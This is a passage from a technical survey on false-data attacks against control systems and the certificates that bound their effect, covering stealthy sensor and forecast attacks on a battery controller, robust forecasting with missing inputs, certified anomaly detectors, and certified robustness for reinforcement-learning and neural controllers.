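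Comparing readings over time catches many errors that a check on simultaneous readings misses. If someone secretly drains a battery, all its meters show the same lower charge, but that charge doesn't follow from the previous one. To evade a check based on the system's dynamics, a false signal has to evolve as the system itself would. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the system's zero dynamics, which are the movements a system can make while its output stays at zero.

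For a battery with one charge meter, the undetectable error is a constant. Suppose the meter has read 3 too high since it was installed. Every reported change in charge is correct, so even an operator who knows demand perfectly finds nothing wrong. The controller holds the battery 3 below its target, which adds 9 an hour to a cost of 225. If the battery leaked 10% of its charge every hour, the error would have to shrink by 10% an hour to stay hidden. In an unstable system, a hidden error can grow.

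The battery is in more danger if the attacker controls both the forecast and the meter. Suppose true demand is 15 and the forecast is 16. The controller discharges 16, and the charge falls by 1. The attacker makes the meter show no change, which is what a demand of 16 would have produced. The residual is zero every hour while the real charge keeps falling, and in the ninth hour the charge passes the limit of 8 below half full. With an accurate meter, it would have settled 1.6 below half full. This is a covert attack, in which false readings cancel the visible effects of another attack, and it removes the whole advantage of re-solving from the measured charge.

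Operators sometimes inject a test signal to see whether the readings respond. This exposes replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back old readings. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals don't help against attacks that have no visible effect on the readings. In a linear system, the responses to the test signal and to the attack add together, so such an attack stays invisible whatever the operator injects. Noise doesn't expose these attacks either, and it gives the attacker more errors to hide among.

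The proofs assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its current state. Pasqualetti and colleagues demonstrate attacks on simulated networks, including one that steals water from a reservoir without affecting any monitored reading.

### After the alarm

An early alarm can prevent much of the damage. In the earlier example of an attacker who waits, a controller that learned trust over a five-hour window lost about 470 before it reacted. A residual test detects the false forecast's error of 6 after one hour. If the controller then plans on 15, it loses about 190 over the same five hours, and the charge stays within its limits.

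What the operator should do next depends on which data are false and what else is available:

- Dropping the forecast and planning on 15 costs up to 23.6 an hour, and about 11 on average over the daily cycle.
- Yesterday's demand, recovered from the charge record, is a better substitute. If demand repeats to within 1 from day to day, the regret is at most 2.6 an hour.
- If the operator keeps the forecast but allows for errors of 2 an hour instead of 0.4, the charge reserve rises from 0.65 to 3.2. The power reserve rises to 2, which is all the battery has to spare when demand is 18.
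- If the charge meter is false, the operator can work out the charge from the last good reading, the recorded discharges and the forecast. With forecast errors of up to 0.4 an hour, this estimate may be off by 2 after five hours.

Once the controller has the correct value for the charge again, ordinary feedback brings a battery from 5 away from its planned level to within 0.3 of it in three hours. Fawzi and colleagues show that little is lost by separating state recovery from control. If any controller can stabilise a system quickly enough despite s false sensors, then the state can also be recovered and passed to a standard controller. This result covers only false sensors, and an attacker who controls the actuators can generally prevent stabilisation.

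The quality of the substitute matters because attackers can set off alarms on purpose. With an alarm threshold of 1.4, undetected errors cost the battery operator at most 4.9 an hour. An attacker who forges one obviously false value a day keeps the operator planning with the substitute value of 15, which costs more than twice as much.

### Forecasting with missing inputs

An operator can drop suspect inputs to its own forecaster and still produce a forecast. Wind power forecasters usually repeat the last good value. Training a separate model for every combination of missing inputs is more accurate, but 24 inputs would require about 16.8 million models.

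*Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) gets close to that accuracy with a few models. Each model corrects its weights according to which inputs are missing, and is trained for the most damaging combination of missing inputs. The algorithm then finds the input whose absence does the most harm and splits the problem in two, with one model for when that input is present and one for when it is missing. It repeats this wherever the gap between the best and worst cases remains large.

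The test of the method used eight neighbouring wind plants in New York State, with the three latest readings from each plant and a weather-based forecast as inputs. For predictions 15 minutes ahead, the algorithm split first on the target plant's latest reading and then, as a second source, on the latest reading from a neighbour whose output closely follows the target's.

When readings disappeared for only one 15-minute period at a time, repeating the last value worked best, and the new method was nearly as good. For longer gaps, the new method was much better. In the hardest test, a working feed had a 20% chance of failing in each period and a failed one had a 90% chance of staying down, so feeds were down about two-thirds of the time. The error was 16.06% with no splits and 7.51% with 20 subsets, and 100 subsets lowered it only to 7.43%. With complete data, the error was 2.58%.

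Missing readings mattered less for predictions four hours ahead, because those relied more on the weather forecast. Stratigakos and Andrianesis assumed that the weather forecast was always available, and their readings went missing at random. An attacker might well choose to disable the weather forecast. The method also doesn't identify which inputs to ignore, so it can complement a detector but not replace one.

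### A detector with a certificate

Many operators use neural networks to spot anomalies that a simple residual test would miss. The network scores each stretch of data and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Small changes to the data can push the score across the threshold, hiding a real anomaly or causing a false alarm.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first anomaly detector with a certificate under dynamic time warping, a distance that compares two series after stretching them in time to align them. It applies the median smoothing described earlier to the detector's score, which guarantees that no alteration of L2 size up to some r changes the decision.

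To convert r into a time-warping distance, they find the largest gap between each reading and any other reading within four time steps. Let M be the largest of these gaps and R the L2 size of all of them together. The decision then holds for every alteration with a time-warping distance of up to

√(M² + r² − R²) − M, if r is greater than R.

Otherwise the certified distance is zero. With r = 0.5 and 50 readings, for example, the certified distance is 0.31 if every gap is 0.05, but there is no certificate if every gap is 0.1. The method therefore suits series that change little from one reading to the next.

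Hourly electricity demand isn't such a series. For a daily cycle between 12 and 18, R is about 18.6 over 50 hours. With the 1,000 noisy copies that Liu and colleagues use, r can't exceed about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, so a certificate would require a standard deviation of at least 7.5 in every hour. That is more than the whole daily swing and would leave the detector little usable signal. Readings taken every few minutes would vary much less over four steps.

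Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight datasets. The share of inputs with a certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%, and the average certified distance from 0.011 to 0.351. A detector with a high share makes stable decisions, but they can still be nearly useless. On credit card data, 99.86% of one detector's inputs had certificates, but its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003. The F1 score accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. On water data, another detector had certificates for 99.46% of inputs, and its F1 score stayed at about 0.51.

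They also attacked one of the detectors with alterations of up to 1.0, far beyond its average certified distances.

| Dataset | F1 score under attack, no defence | Certified for L2 alterations | Certified for time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The gains over the L2 version are encouraging, but at this attack size they are measured results that the guarantee mostly doesn't cover. The certificate ensures that small changes can't disguise an anomaly the detector would otherwise catch. It doesn't protect a controller from the most worrying case, a forged forecast that looks like an ordinary day, because the detector may certify that forecast as normal.

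### One forecast with nothing to compare it with

Methods that locate false data need redundant sources, and a controller with one outside forecast has almost none. The forecast counts as one sensor, and these methods cannot correct a corrupted sensor when it is the only one. The battery's charge acts as a second source, but only for demand and only after the hour has passed.

An operator also cannot use the uncorrupted hours of a forecast to identify a corrupted one. State estimation works because the laws of the system tie each reading to the next, but no such law governs future demand. Demand does have patterns, such as a daily cycle and a usual range, which narrow down the possible values as other side information does. If the operator knows only that demand lies between 12 and 18, a forged forecast within that range can be wrong by as much as 6, and following it can cost up to 94 an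 hour.

A second supplier's forecast would reveal a disagreement but not which supplier is right. The operator could plan halfway between the two forecasts, with an error of at most half the gap plus the honest supplier's ordinary error. With three suppliers, the operator can take the middle value for each hour. If honest forecasts are accurate to within 0.4 and only one supplier is false in any given hour, the regret is at most 0.42 an hour, whatever the false supplier sends and even if the attacker switches between suppliers from hour to hour. The suppliers have to be independent, because if all three use the same weather data, an attacker who alters that data can shift all three forecasts at once.

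## Certificates for learned controllers that see corrupted signals

When an operator can neither find the false data nor replace them, the controller has to act on what it receives. A model-based controller can prepare for this by changing its optimisation, for example with a stronger feedback gain or tighter limits. A learned controller has no optimisation to change, because it is a neural network, called a policy, that turns an observation, such as the measured charge and the forecast, directly into an action. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to maximise total reward. For the battery, the reward would be the negative of the cost.

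A false observation can do harm after the action it causes. If a forged forecast makes the network discharge the battery too much at nine o'clock, the battery will have less charge at ten than it otherwise would. That charge level may have been rare in training, so the network can respond badly even if its next observation is correct. A bound on a single output of the network doesn't cover these later effects.

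Certifying each action separately is one way around the problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) checks whether any observation within a stated error could change the policy's action. If no such observation exists at any step, the whole episode (one complete run of the task) goes as it would without an attack. But if ten steps fail the check and each has two possible actions, the worst total reward could come from any of 1,024 sequences. With a continuous action such as a discharge, the method can only bound how far the action moves, and the effect on the reward is hard to determine.

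### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Many learned controllers estimate a Q-value for each action, the total reward expected from taking that action now and acting well afterwards, and then take the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state. CARRL, a defence by Lütjens, Everett and How, keeps the trained network and changes only how the controller chooses an action from its Q-values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, and Everett, Lütjens and How added further guarantees and tests in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

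At each step, CARRL uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value across all states within the error bound of the observation. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose demand is zero, the battery can discharge either 0 or 1 this hour, and the charge reading is 0.8 but may be off by up to 1. If the reading is right, the total cost, including all future costs, is 1.68 for discharging 0 and 1.70 for discharging 1, so an ordinary controller discharges 0. CARRL discharges 1 because the total cost of doing so is at most 5.28 at any possible charge, whereas discharging 0 costs 8.48 if the true charge is 1.8.

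The certificate bounds the regret, which is how much value the chosen action can lose compared with the best action for the true state. It subtracts the chosen action's guaranteed value from the highest value any action could have in any possible state. In the example this gives 5.28, because the cost would be zero if the battery were exactly half full. This bound is loose because the two values come from different battery charges, and the actual loss can't exceed 3.27. Discharging nothing would have limited the loss to 3.21, so CARRL protects against a high cost but doesn't minimise the worst-case regret.

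Everett and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the trained network gives the correct Q-values. Kumar, Levine and Feizi object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that CARRL therefore certifies the network's estimate rather than the reward earned. If the Q-values were exact, the losses at each step would add up to the total loss, as the hourly terms did in the battery's regret formula. Even then, an operator could add up the certificates only as the episode unfolded, because the attack affects which states come next.

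CARRL's test scores are measurements, and it doesn't certify a total reward. In the cart-pole task, a controller keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns 1 point for each step, up to 200. A network with two layers of four units scored 200 without an attack and 105 when an attacker could change every reading by up to 0.075. With CARRL allowing for errors of 0.1, the network scored 200 under the same attack.

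In a task where a vehicle had to avoid a pedestrian, allowances above about 0.2 reduced the reward, and at 2.0 the vehicle steered away and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the defence itself, because very cautious actions lead to states unlike those in training, and the Q-values for these unfamiliar states are wrong.

### Adding noise and certifying the total reward

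Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly and allow individual actions to change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it. The attacker may alter any of the observations, but all the alterations in an episode together can have an L2 size of at most B. If the noisy controller reaches some total reward in a share p of episodes without an attack, then under any such attack it still does so with probability at least

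Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

| Episodes that reach the target without an attack | Guaranteed if B = σ/2 | Guaranteed if B = σ | Guaranteed if B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |

The formula is the same one that underlies the median certificate for forecasters, but it needs a new proof. An attacker who watches the controller's actions learns something about the noise so far and can use it to choose the next alteration. The earlier proof relied on the altered observations following a shifted copy of the original Gaussian distribution, and this no longer holds when the attacker adapts.

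The new proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before the last two observations is fixed, the worst case depends only on the combined size of the alterations to them. The attacker can therefore do just as well by using the whole remaining budget on the earlier one. Repeating this argument moves the budget back one step at a time until all of it falls on the first observation, when the attacker has nothing to adapt to. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which an attack achieves the bound exactly, so a tighter bound would need further assumptions about the task.

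The certified rewards were estimated from 10,000 noisy episodes per task, with 95% confidence. The tasks were cart-pole (200 steps), the video game Freeway (250 steps), a car climbing a hill (at most 999 steps) and one round of Pong (about 100 steps). In cart-pole and one-round Pong, the smoothed controller's guaranteed average reward was higher than the measured average reward of an unprotected controller under attack.

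The guarantee did not achieve this for a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has scored 21 goals. The formula has to allow for tasks in which one false observation ruins everything that follows. But each round of Pong starts almost afresh, so a false observation can lose the controller little more than one goal. The battery is similar, because feedback removes most of an error within a few hours.

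*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the alteration at each step to ε instead of setting a budget for the whole episode. The total alteration over H steps can then reach ε√H, so the guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer. If ε is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation and the episode has 200 steps, the median reward under attack is only guaranteed to be at least the 8th percentile of rewards without an attack.

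*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that *CROP* was designed for an attacker who does not adapt. The percentile guarantee still holds if the attacker adapts, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same formula for an adaptive attacker with B = ε√H.

*CROP* also includes a method that avoids the √H penalty by searching through the possible outcomes. It averages the Q-values over noisy copies of each observation to work out which actions an alteration of size ε could cause, then follows every resulting sequence and takes the lowest total reward. The search covers adaptive attackers because it includes every action they could cause, but it requires a deterministic environment. The number of sequences can grow very large, although Wu and colleagues reduce it by discarding branches that can't change the result.

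The certificates were applied to controllers from nine training methods. On Freeway, the certified reward of some controllers equalled their measured reward under attack over a wide range of error sizes, so those certificates were as tight as possible in that range. On Pong, the search guaranteed a reward above zero only for small errors. Some controllers with the same measured reward under attack had very different certificates, so testing alone would not have shown an operator this difference between them.

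Later work has tightened the bounds but has not moved to much harder tasks. The method in the 2023 paper searches over all distributions of outcomes close to the one without an attack, and its certified rewards exceeded those of Kumar and colleagues under larger attacks, especially on Freeway. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extended this approach to operators who care more about bad outcomes than about the average. They tested it on cart-pole, a simulated lunar landing and a machine-maintenance problem.

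Controllers trained to be moderately risk-averse generally had higher certified rewards than those trained only to maximise average reward, even when the certificate was for average reward. In the maintenance problem, a risk-averse controller repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change its decision. Too much risk aversion lowered the certified reward because the controller made unnecessary repairs.

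The 2026 paper assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem implies that the bound also holds for an attack of the same total size spread over the episode. The size of the errors is a greater limitation. The lunar-landing test used noise of 0.05 and considered errors of up to 1. For a result that occurs in 99.9% of episodes without an attack, the formula guarantees a rate of only 18% at an error of 0.2.

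### Proving that the system stays near its target

Smoothing requires only the ability to run the system many times. An operator who also has the system's equations and the network's weights can verify the closed loop, meaning the controller and the system together.

Reachability analysis calculates, step by step, every state that the closed loop could reach. Suppose the battery starts within 4 of half full, demand is zero, and each charge reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. A controller that discharges 0.618 times the reading then keeps the charge within 1.84 of half full after one hour, 1.01 after two and 0.70 after three. The guarantee covers only the steps calculated. Plain interval arithmetic, which treats the charge and the discharge as unrelated, would give a bound of 6.8 after one hour, and the bound would grow every hour after that.

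A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee with no time limit. It measures how far the system is from its target, and the proof shows that this distance falls at every step. For the battery, the distance from half full, |x|, can serve as the Lyapunov function. With the same reading error, the distance after one step is at most 0.382|x| + 0.309, which is smaller than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.5. The charge therefore approaches the band within 0.5 of half full and, once inside, never leaves it, whatever false readings the attacker chooses.

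If a neural network replaces the 0.618 rule, a verifier must check that the distance falls for every charge outside the band and every reading the attacker could produce. At a true charge of 3, for example, the reading can be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, and the network's discharge must lie between 0 and 6 for every reading in that range.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to set up such a proof in α,β-CROWN, a widely used verification program. Its example, the Van der Pol oscillator, has only two states. The proof covers the region between an inner and an outer level of the Lyapunov function. It leaves out the region inside the inner level, just as the battery proof leaves out its band of 0.5.

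Verification is harder under output feedback, where the controller receives only some measurements and must estimate the rest of the state. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included this problem for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. One network estimated the drone's state and another controlled the drone. Both networks were shallow, and verifiers had 200 seconds to check each randomly chosen part of the operating region.

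Work from 2026 addresses two of the obstacles, network size and noisy measurements. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the limits of verifiers have restricted the choice of network, and that several earlier studies used only two layers. It trains networks whose slopes are limited by design, and uses their second and third derivatives to tighten the bounds. A verification algorithm for graphics processors then checks the region piece by piece, much faster than before.

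This method handles disturbances to the system but assumes the controller knows the state. For the battery, an error in the demand forecast has the same effect as a disturbance, so this kind of certificate can cover a forged forecast. It doesn't cover a forged charge reading, because the controller would then have the wrong state.

*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) covers noisy measurements. It allows the Lyapunov function to rise at one step if a weighted sum over the next two steps is low enough, which makes a suitable function easier to find. With equal weights, the values 10, 11 and 8 could pass, because the last two average less than 10. Without measurement noise, the condition guarantees that the system converges to its target. With noise, and under some further assumptions, the system ends up within a distance that depends on the size of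 the noise plus a fixed margin. An attacker who adds errors of the same size to the readings can't push the system beyond that distance, but the bound includes the fixed margin even when the readings are accurate.

### From a sensing error to the path followed

All these proofs take the size of the reading error as given. When a network estimates the state from camera images, the error depends on where the system is, because the network is usually most accurate near the situations it was trained on. A reading error can therefore push the system away from those situations, which makes the next error larger.

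*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) shows when this spiral can't happen. For linear systems, it first bounds the distance from the intended path:

distance ≤ planned distance + (gain from sensing error to state) × (size of the sensing error).

The planned distance is how far the system would stray with perfect sensing. The gain depends on the controller, so the designer can calculate it and keep it small. This gain equals 1 for the battery with a feedback gain of 0.618, which agrees with the earlier example where a meter that always read 3 too high held the battery 3 below its target.

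The second step uses a limit on how fast the sensing error grows with distance from the training data. Suppose a camera-based reading of the battery's charge has an error of at most 0.2 at half full, and this limit rises by 0.3 for every unit of distance from there. If the error has never exceeded E, the charge is at most E away from half full, so the next error is at most 0.2 + 0.3E. Setting this equal to E gives E = 0.29. If the battery starts at half full, the error therefore never exceeds 0.29 and the charge stays within 0.29 of half full. If the limit rose by 1 or more per unit, the equation would have no positive solution and the argument would give no guarantee.

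*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) estimates a separate error bound for each state from data, then trains a controller and a certificate together to tolerate errors within those bounds. It tests this method on two simple systems with artificial errors and on a driving simulator with a neural network for vision. An attacker who alters the images can exceed bounds estimated from ordinary data, so the bounds would have to be combined with a certificate for the vision network.

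Aiming for the most accurate sensing may also be a mistake. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove that estimators tuned for accuracy on their training data tend to do badly when the sensor behaves differently in use. Training on more varied data makes them more robust but limits their accuracy under normal conditions.

### How they compare with certificates for model-based controllers

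| Certificate | What it bounds | For how long | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solving from the measured charge | Regret | Any horizon | A linear model, a quadratic cost and no active limits |
| Robust MPC | Charge and power | Indefinitely | A model and a limit on every error |
| CARRL | Value lost by one action | One step | Correct Q-values and access to the network |
| Policy smoothing | Chance of reaching a total reward | One episode | Many runs without an attack and a limit on the total error |
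| Lyapunov proof for a neural controller | Distance from the target | Indefinitely | A model, access to the network and a limit on every error |

A Lyapunov proof for a learned controller comes closest to the guarantees for model-based controllers, but it requires the same knowledge of the system. An operator with a good model of a simple battery could use robust MPC instead and avoid having to verify a learned controller. The proof is more useful for fast nonlinear systems such as drones, where solving an optimisation at every step may take too long.

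Policy smoothing works without a model, but its certificates are looser because it ignores what the operator knows about the system. Suppose an attacker can change the next hour's demand value by up to 0.4 in every observation. By the earlier regret formula, a controller that re-solves each hour loses at most 0.16 an hour to this attack, or about 19 over 120 hours.

An operator who treats the same controller as a black box has to add noise to the demand value. By an original calculation, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least about 1.3 for 10,000 runs to support a certificate for the median cost. This noise adds about 200 to the cost of an ordinary run. The certificate guarantees only that the median cost under attack is within about 300 of the lowest possible. An operator might accept a gap of 300, which is about 1% of the ordinary cost, but it is about 15 times the bound from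 the model, and half of the attacked runs could exceed it.

For limits on charge and power, a learned controller can borrow a model-based guarantee. The earlier fallback rule changes any discharge outside a safe range, and works whether an optimiser or a neural network proposed it. If the charge reading may be wrong by up to 1, the operator only has to narrow the range by 1 at each end:

reading + 11 ≤ discharge ≤ reading + 19.

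The battery then stays within its limits even if the attacker fully controls the network's output, as long as the reading error remains below 1 and the attacker can't bypass the rule.

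## What certificates cannot promise outside classification

Certificates for classifiers can guarantee that a label won't change, but those for controllers mostly limit how much a forecast, a cost or a charge can change. A short argument shows why they can't guarantee more in general.

### Why an action can't stay fixed

A controller would have to ignore its forecast if it guaranteed, for any forecast, that a change of less than 0.1 in L2 distance would never alter the battery's discharge. For example, a forecast with a demand of 12 in all 24 hours is about 29 away from one with a demand of 18, so roughly 300 steps of less than 0.1 lead from one to the other. Since no step can change the discharge, it must be the same for both forecasts. A similar chain of steps connects any two forecasts.

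The argument does not apply to classifiers because their guarantee has gaps. An input on the boundary between two labels gets no certificate, and every chain of inputs from one label to another crosses a boundary. A continuous action has no such boundaries, and so no margin, which is the distance to the nearest one. Raising the forecast for the coming hour by 0.1 raises the discharge of a battery that re-solves every hour by 0.06, whatever its charge. Smoothing or retraining can weaken this response, but removing it would also remove the benefit of the forecast. A defence can therefore keep the original actions exactly only if those actions change in steps.

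On/off decisions change in steps. Suppose a one-hour battery starts at its target and can discharge only 4 or 8. If demand is 10, discharging 4 costs 52 and discharging 8 costs 68. The two costs are equal when demand is 12, so with a forecast of 10, any error smaller than 2 leaves the action unchanged. The factory that scheduled production by electricity prices had a similar margin, because its best schedule changed only when prices moved far enough.

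Rounding every action to a few levels would create a margin, but it would also concentrate the sensitivity at the thresholds. If true demand is 11.5 and the forecast is 12.1, the two-level battery discharges 8 instead of 4 and loses 4. A battery with continuously adjustable discharge would lose only 0.18 from the same error.

### Choosing a tolerance

Without a margin, the operator has to decide how much movement is acceptable. The centre of the tolerance also matters. Zhang and Frank object that *RS-Reg* and α-trimming keep the output close to the original model's prediction, although the operator uses the smoothed one. If the original model forecasts 15, the smoothed model forecasts 15.3 and the tolerance is 0.4, the smoothed forecast can fall by 0.7 but rise by only 0.1 before it leaves the permitted range. Zhang and Frank centre their certificate on the smoothed forecast instead.

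A wider tolerance increases the certified alteration slowly. If ε is the tolerance and s the spread of the forecasts on noisy copies, their bound from the spread alone certifies alterations up to

σ √(log(1 + ε²/s²)).

With s = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.5 certifies alterations up to 0.83σ. Raising the tolerance to 5, which would be useless for most purposes, increases this limit only to 2.15σ.

A tight bound on forecast error does not always give a tight bound on cost. For a battery that re-solves every hour, hourly errors of up to h cause a regret of at most 2.618h² an hour, so an operator who accepts an extra 1% on an hourly cost of 225 can tolerate errors of up to 0.93. But for a plan fixed 120 hours ahead, if every forecast value were too high by 0.93, the regret would be about 500,000, or 18 times the cost of an ordinary stretch.

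### Longer histories and more decisions

An error of 0.1 in every hour of a 168-hour week has an L2 size of 0.1 × √168, or about 1.3. The earlier examples kept the error at half the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. To do the same here, the operator would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 to every hour, which is 26 times the hourly error. For four weeks of history, the standard deviation would have to be 5.2, nearly as large as the daily swing in demand from 12 to 18.

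How much the longer history matters depends on the forecaster. If it averages all 168 values equally, an L2 alteration of 1.3 can move its forecast by at most 0.1, which is also the most that hourly errors of 0.1 can move it. If it repeats the latest value, the L2 certificate is 1.3, thirteen times what hourly errors of 0.1 can cause, because the L2 bound allows the attacker to put the whole alteration into the latest hour.

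In *RS-Reg*, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues cite a related limit that has been proved for classifiers. When alterations are measured in an Lp norm with p above 2, the largest alteration that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values. If the norm measures the largest change to any single value, this becomes 1/√d. The proofs do not cover regression, and a forecaster with a small, steady slope may do better than this limit.

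However, sampling has much the same effect on median certificates. The operator needs enough noisy copies for at least one to fall beyond the relevant percentile, and that percentile becomes more extreme as the alteration grows relative to the noise. The table shows the fewest copies that can give any upper limit on the median, for two probabilities that the limit is wrong. The figures are original calculations for errors of 0.1 an hour and smoothing noise of 0.65.

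| Length of history | Alteration relative to noise | Copies, failure probability 0.001 | Copies, failure probability 0.0000011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 hours | σ | 40 | 80 |
| 1 week | 2σ | about 300 | about 600 |
| 16 days | 3σ | about 5,100 | about 10,100 |
| 4 weeks | 4σ | about 218,000 | about 432,000 |

Certificates that rest on random samples can fail by chance. Liu and colleagues set the failure probability at 0.001 for their anomaly detector. An operator who makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year should expect about nine failures at that rate, or 876 at the 90% confidence in Zhang and Frank's experiments. The last column of the table uses a failure probability low enough that the chance of any failure in a year is 1%, which requires only about twice as many copies. The length of the history is therefore a greater obstacle than the number of decisions.

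A failure means that the calculated limit is too low, which does harm only if an attack exploits the gap in the same hour. For a battery that corrects itself from the measured charge, one such hour adds little to the yearly cost. Breaching a limit on charge or power is more serious, because even a single breach may damage equipment.

### Finishing within the control step

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of smoothing. The operator has to balance the chance of wrongly claiming robustness, the chance of missing robustness that exists, and the number of samples. Liu and colleagues also name sampling time as a limitation but report no measured times. Such measurements seem to be scarce.

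Zhang and Frank used 5,000 noisy copies in several tests. An hourly controller that ran that many one after another would have 0.72 seconds for each, and a controller that acts every second would have 0.2 milliseconds. The runs are independent, so the operator can split them among processors. Run time is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty for slow systems such as the example battery, unless each run also includes a large optimisation.

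The operator could calculate the certificate later, but needs the smoothed forecast before acting. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) notes that practical systems replace the exact mean with an average over a finite number of copies. With a spread of 0.5 and 100 copies, this average has a standard error of 0.05, which takes up part of the tolerance even without an attack.

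### Which errors count as small

The choice of distance determines which attacks a certificate covers. An L2 certificate of 1.3 over a week of hourly data covers every attack that changes each value by at most 0.1. However, a certificate for hourly errors of up to 0.1 guarantees an L2 certificate of only 0.1, because a larger L2 error could fall entirely in one hour.

The table compares four false forecasts for a week in which demand cycles between 12 and 18. The regret figures are original calculations for a battery whose controller re-optimises every hour.

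| False forecast | L2 size | Largest hourly error | Regret over the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high in every hour | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1.3 too high in one hour | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Daily cycle one hour early | 7.2 | 0.8 | 126 |
| Daily cycle 12 hours late | 55 | 6 | 7,400 |

Liu and colleagues argue that L2 distance is a poor measure for time series, because a small shift in time can produce a large L2 error without changing what the series means. The forecast that runs one hour early is only about 0.14 from the truth in time-warping distance if the week starts at a daily peak. Time warping therefore suits an anomaly detector, which should recognise the same pattern even when it arrives an hour early. A controller needs the timing to be right, although a shift of one hour costs the battery less than 1%.

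Time-warping distance is never larger than L2 distance, so a time-warping certificate covers every L2 error of the same size. Converting an L2 certificate into a time-warping one is harder, and the formula Liu and colleagues use appears to overstate the certified distance. In the earlier example, each of the 50 readings differed from its neighbours by at most 0.05, and the L2 certificate was 0.5. Altering every reading by 0.0707 produces an error with an L2 size of 0.5. In their proof, only the 0.0207 by which each alteration exceeds the gap counts towards the lower bound on time-warping distance, so the bound for all 50 readings is 0.15. Their formula gives 0.31. The proof they outline supports a certified distance of only r − R, where r is the L2 certificate and R is the L2 size of the gaps, so their published distances may also be too large.

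*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) compares series by summary statistics. In its experiments, some altered series were further from the original, in both L2 distance and largest error, than series from two different classes were from each other. A ball large enough to include those altered series can therefore include series that should have a different label.

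Their certificate is for classifiers and would be a poor fit for a battery unless the statistics recorded when demand occurs. The forecast that runs 12 hours late has the same mean, spread, maximum and minimum as actual demand, yet it raises the week's cost by nearly a fifth. For forecasts, a limit on each hour's error is easier to justify, because an operator can often check each value against its usual range. An attacker who can shift the whole record earlier or later would need separate treatment.

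### Accuracy lost to robustness

Smoothing doesn't reduce the sensitivity of a linear forecaster, so making one more robust requires different weights. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate how much accuracy this must cost. They assume independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, true weights θ₀ and unpredictable noise of variance σ₀². A forecaster with weights θ has an average squared error of

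σ₀² + |θ − θ₀|².

An attacker who can alter the inputs by an L2 size of η does the most damage by aligning the alteration with the weights. This moves the forecast by η|θ| in whichever direction it was already wrong. Averaging the square of the larger error gives

σ₀² + |θ − θ₀|² + η²|θ|² + 2√(2/π) η|θ| √(σ₀² + |θ − θ₀|²).

Smaller weights reduce the terms with η|θ|, but |θ − θ₀|² grows as the weights move away from their true values θ₀. Javanmard and colleagues prove that the best compromise is always to multiply the true weights by a single factor below 1. No linear forecaster can do better, even with unlimited data and computing power.

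Their formulas give the following figures when η = 0.5 and when σ₀ and the L2 norm of the true weights are both 1, which makes half the variation predictable.

| Weights | Squared error without an attack | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 20% smaller | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 48% smaller | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The last row has the lowest possible error under attack. Most of the improvement comes in much earlier rows, because ordinary accuracy falls with the square of the reduction in the weights. Raising the battery's feedback gain had a similar effect on its nominal cost. The forecaster's median certificate is η times the norm of the weights, so making the weights 20% smaller also tightens the certificate by 20%.

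Adversarial training, which fits the weights to deliberately altered examples, can improve accuracy on unaltered data when there are fewer examples than weights, but reduces it when data is plentiful. An hourly forecaster with 168 inputs and a year of records has about 52 examples per weight, so adversarial training should reduce that accuracy, although examples from consecutive hours overlap and carry less information than independent ones.

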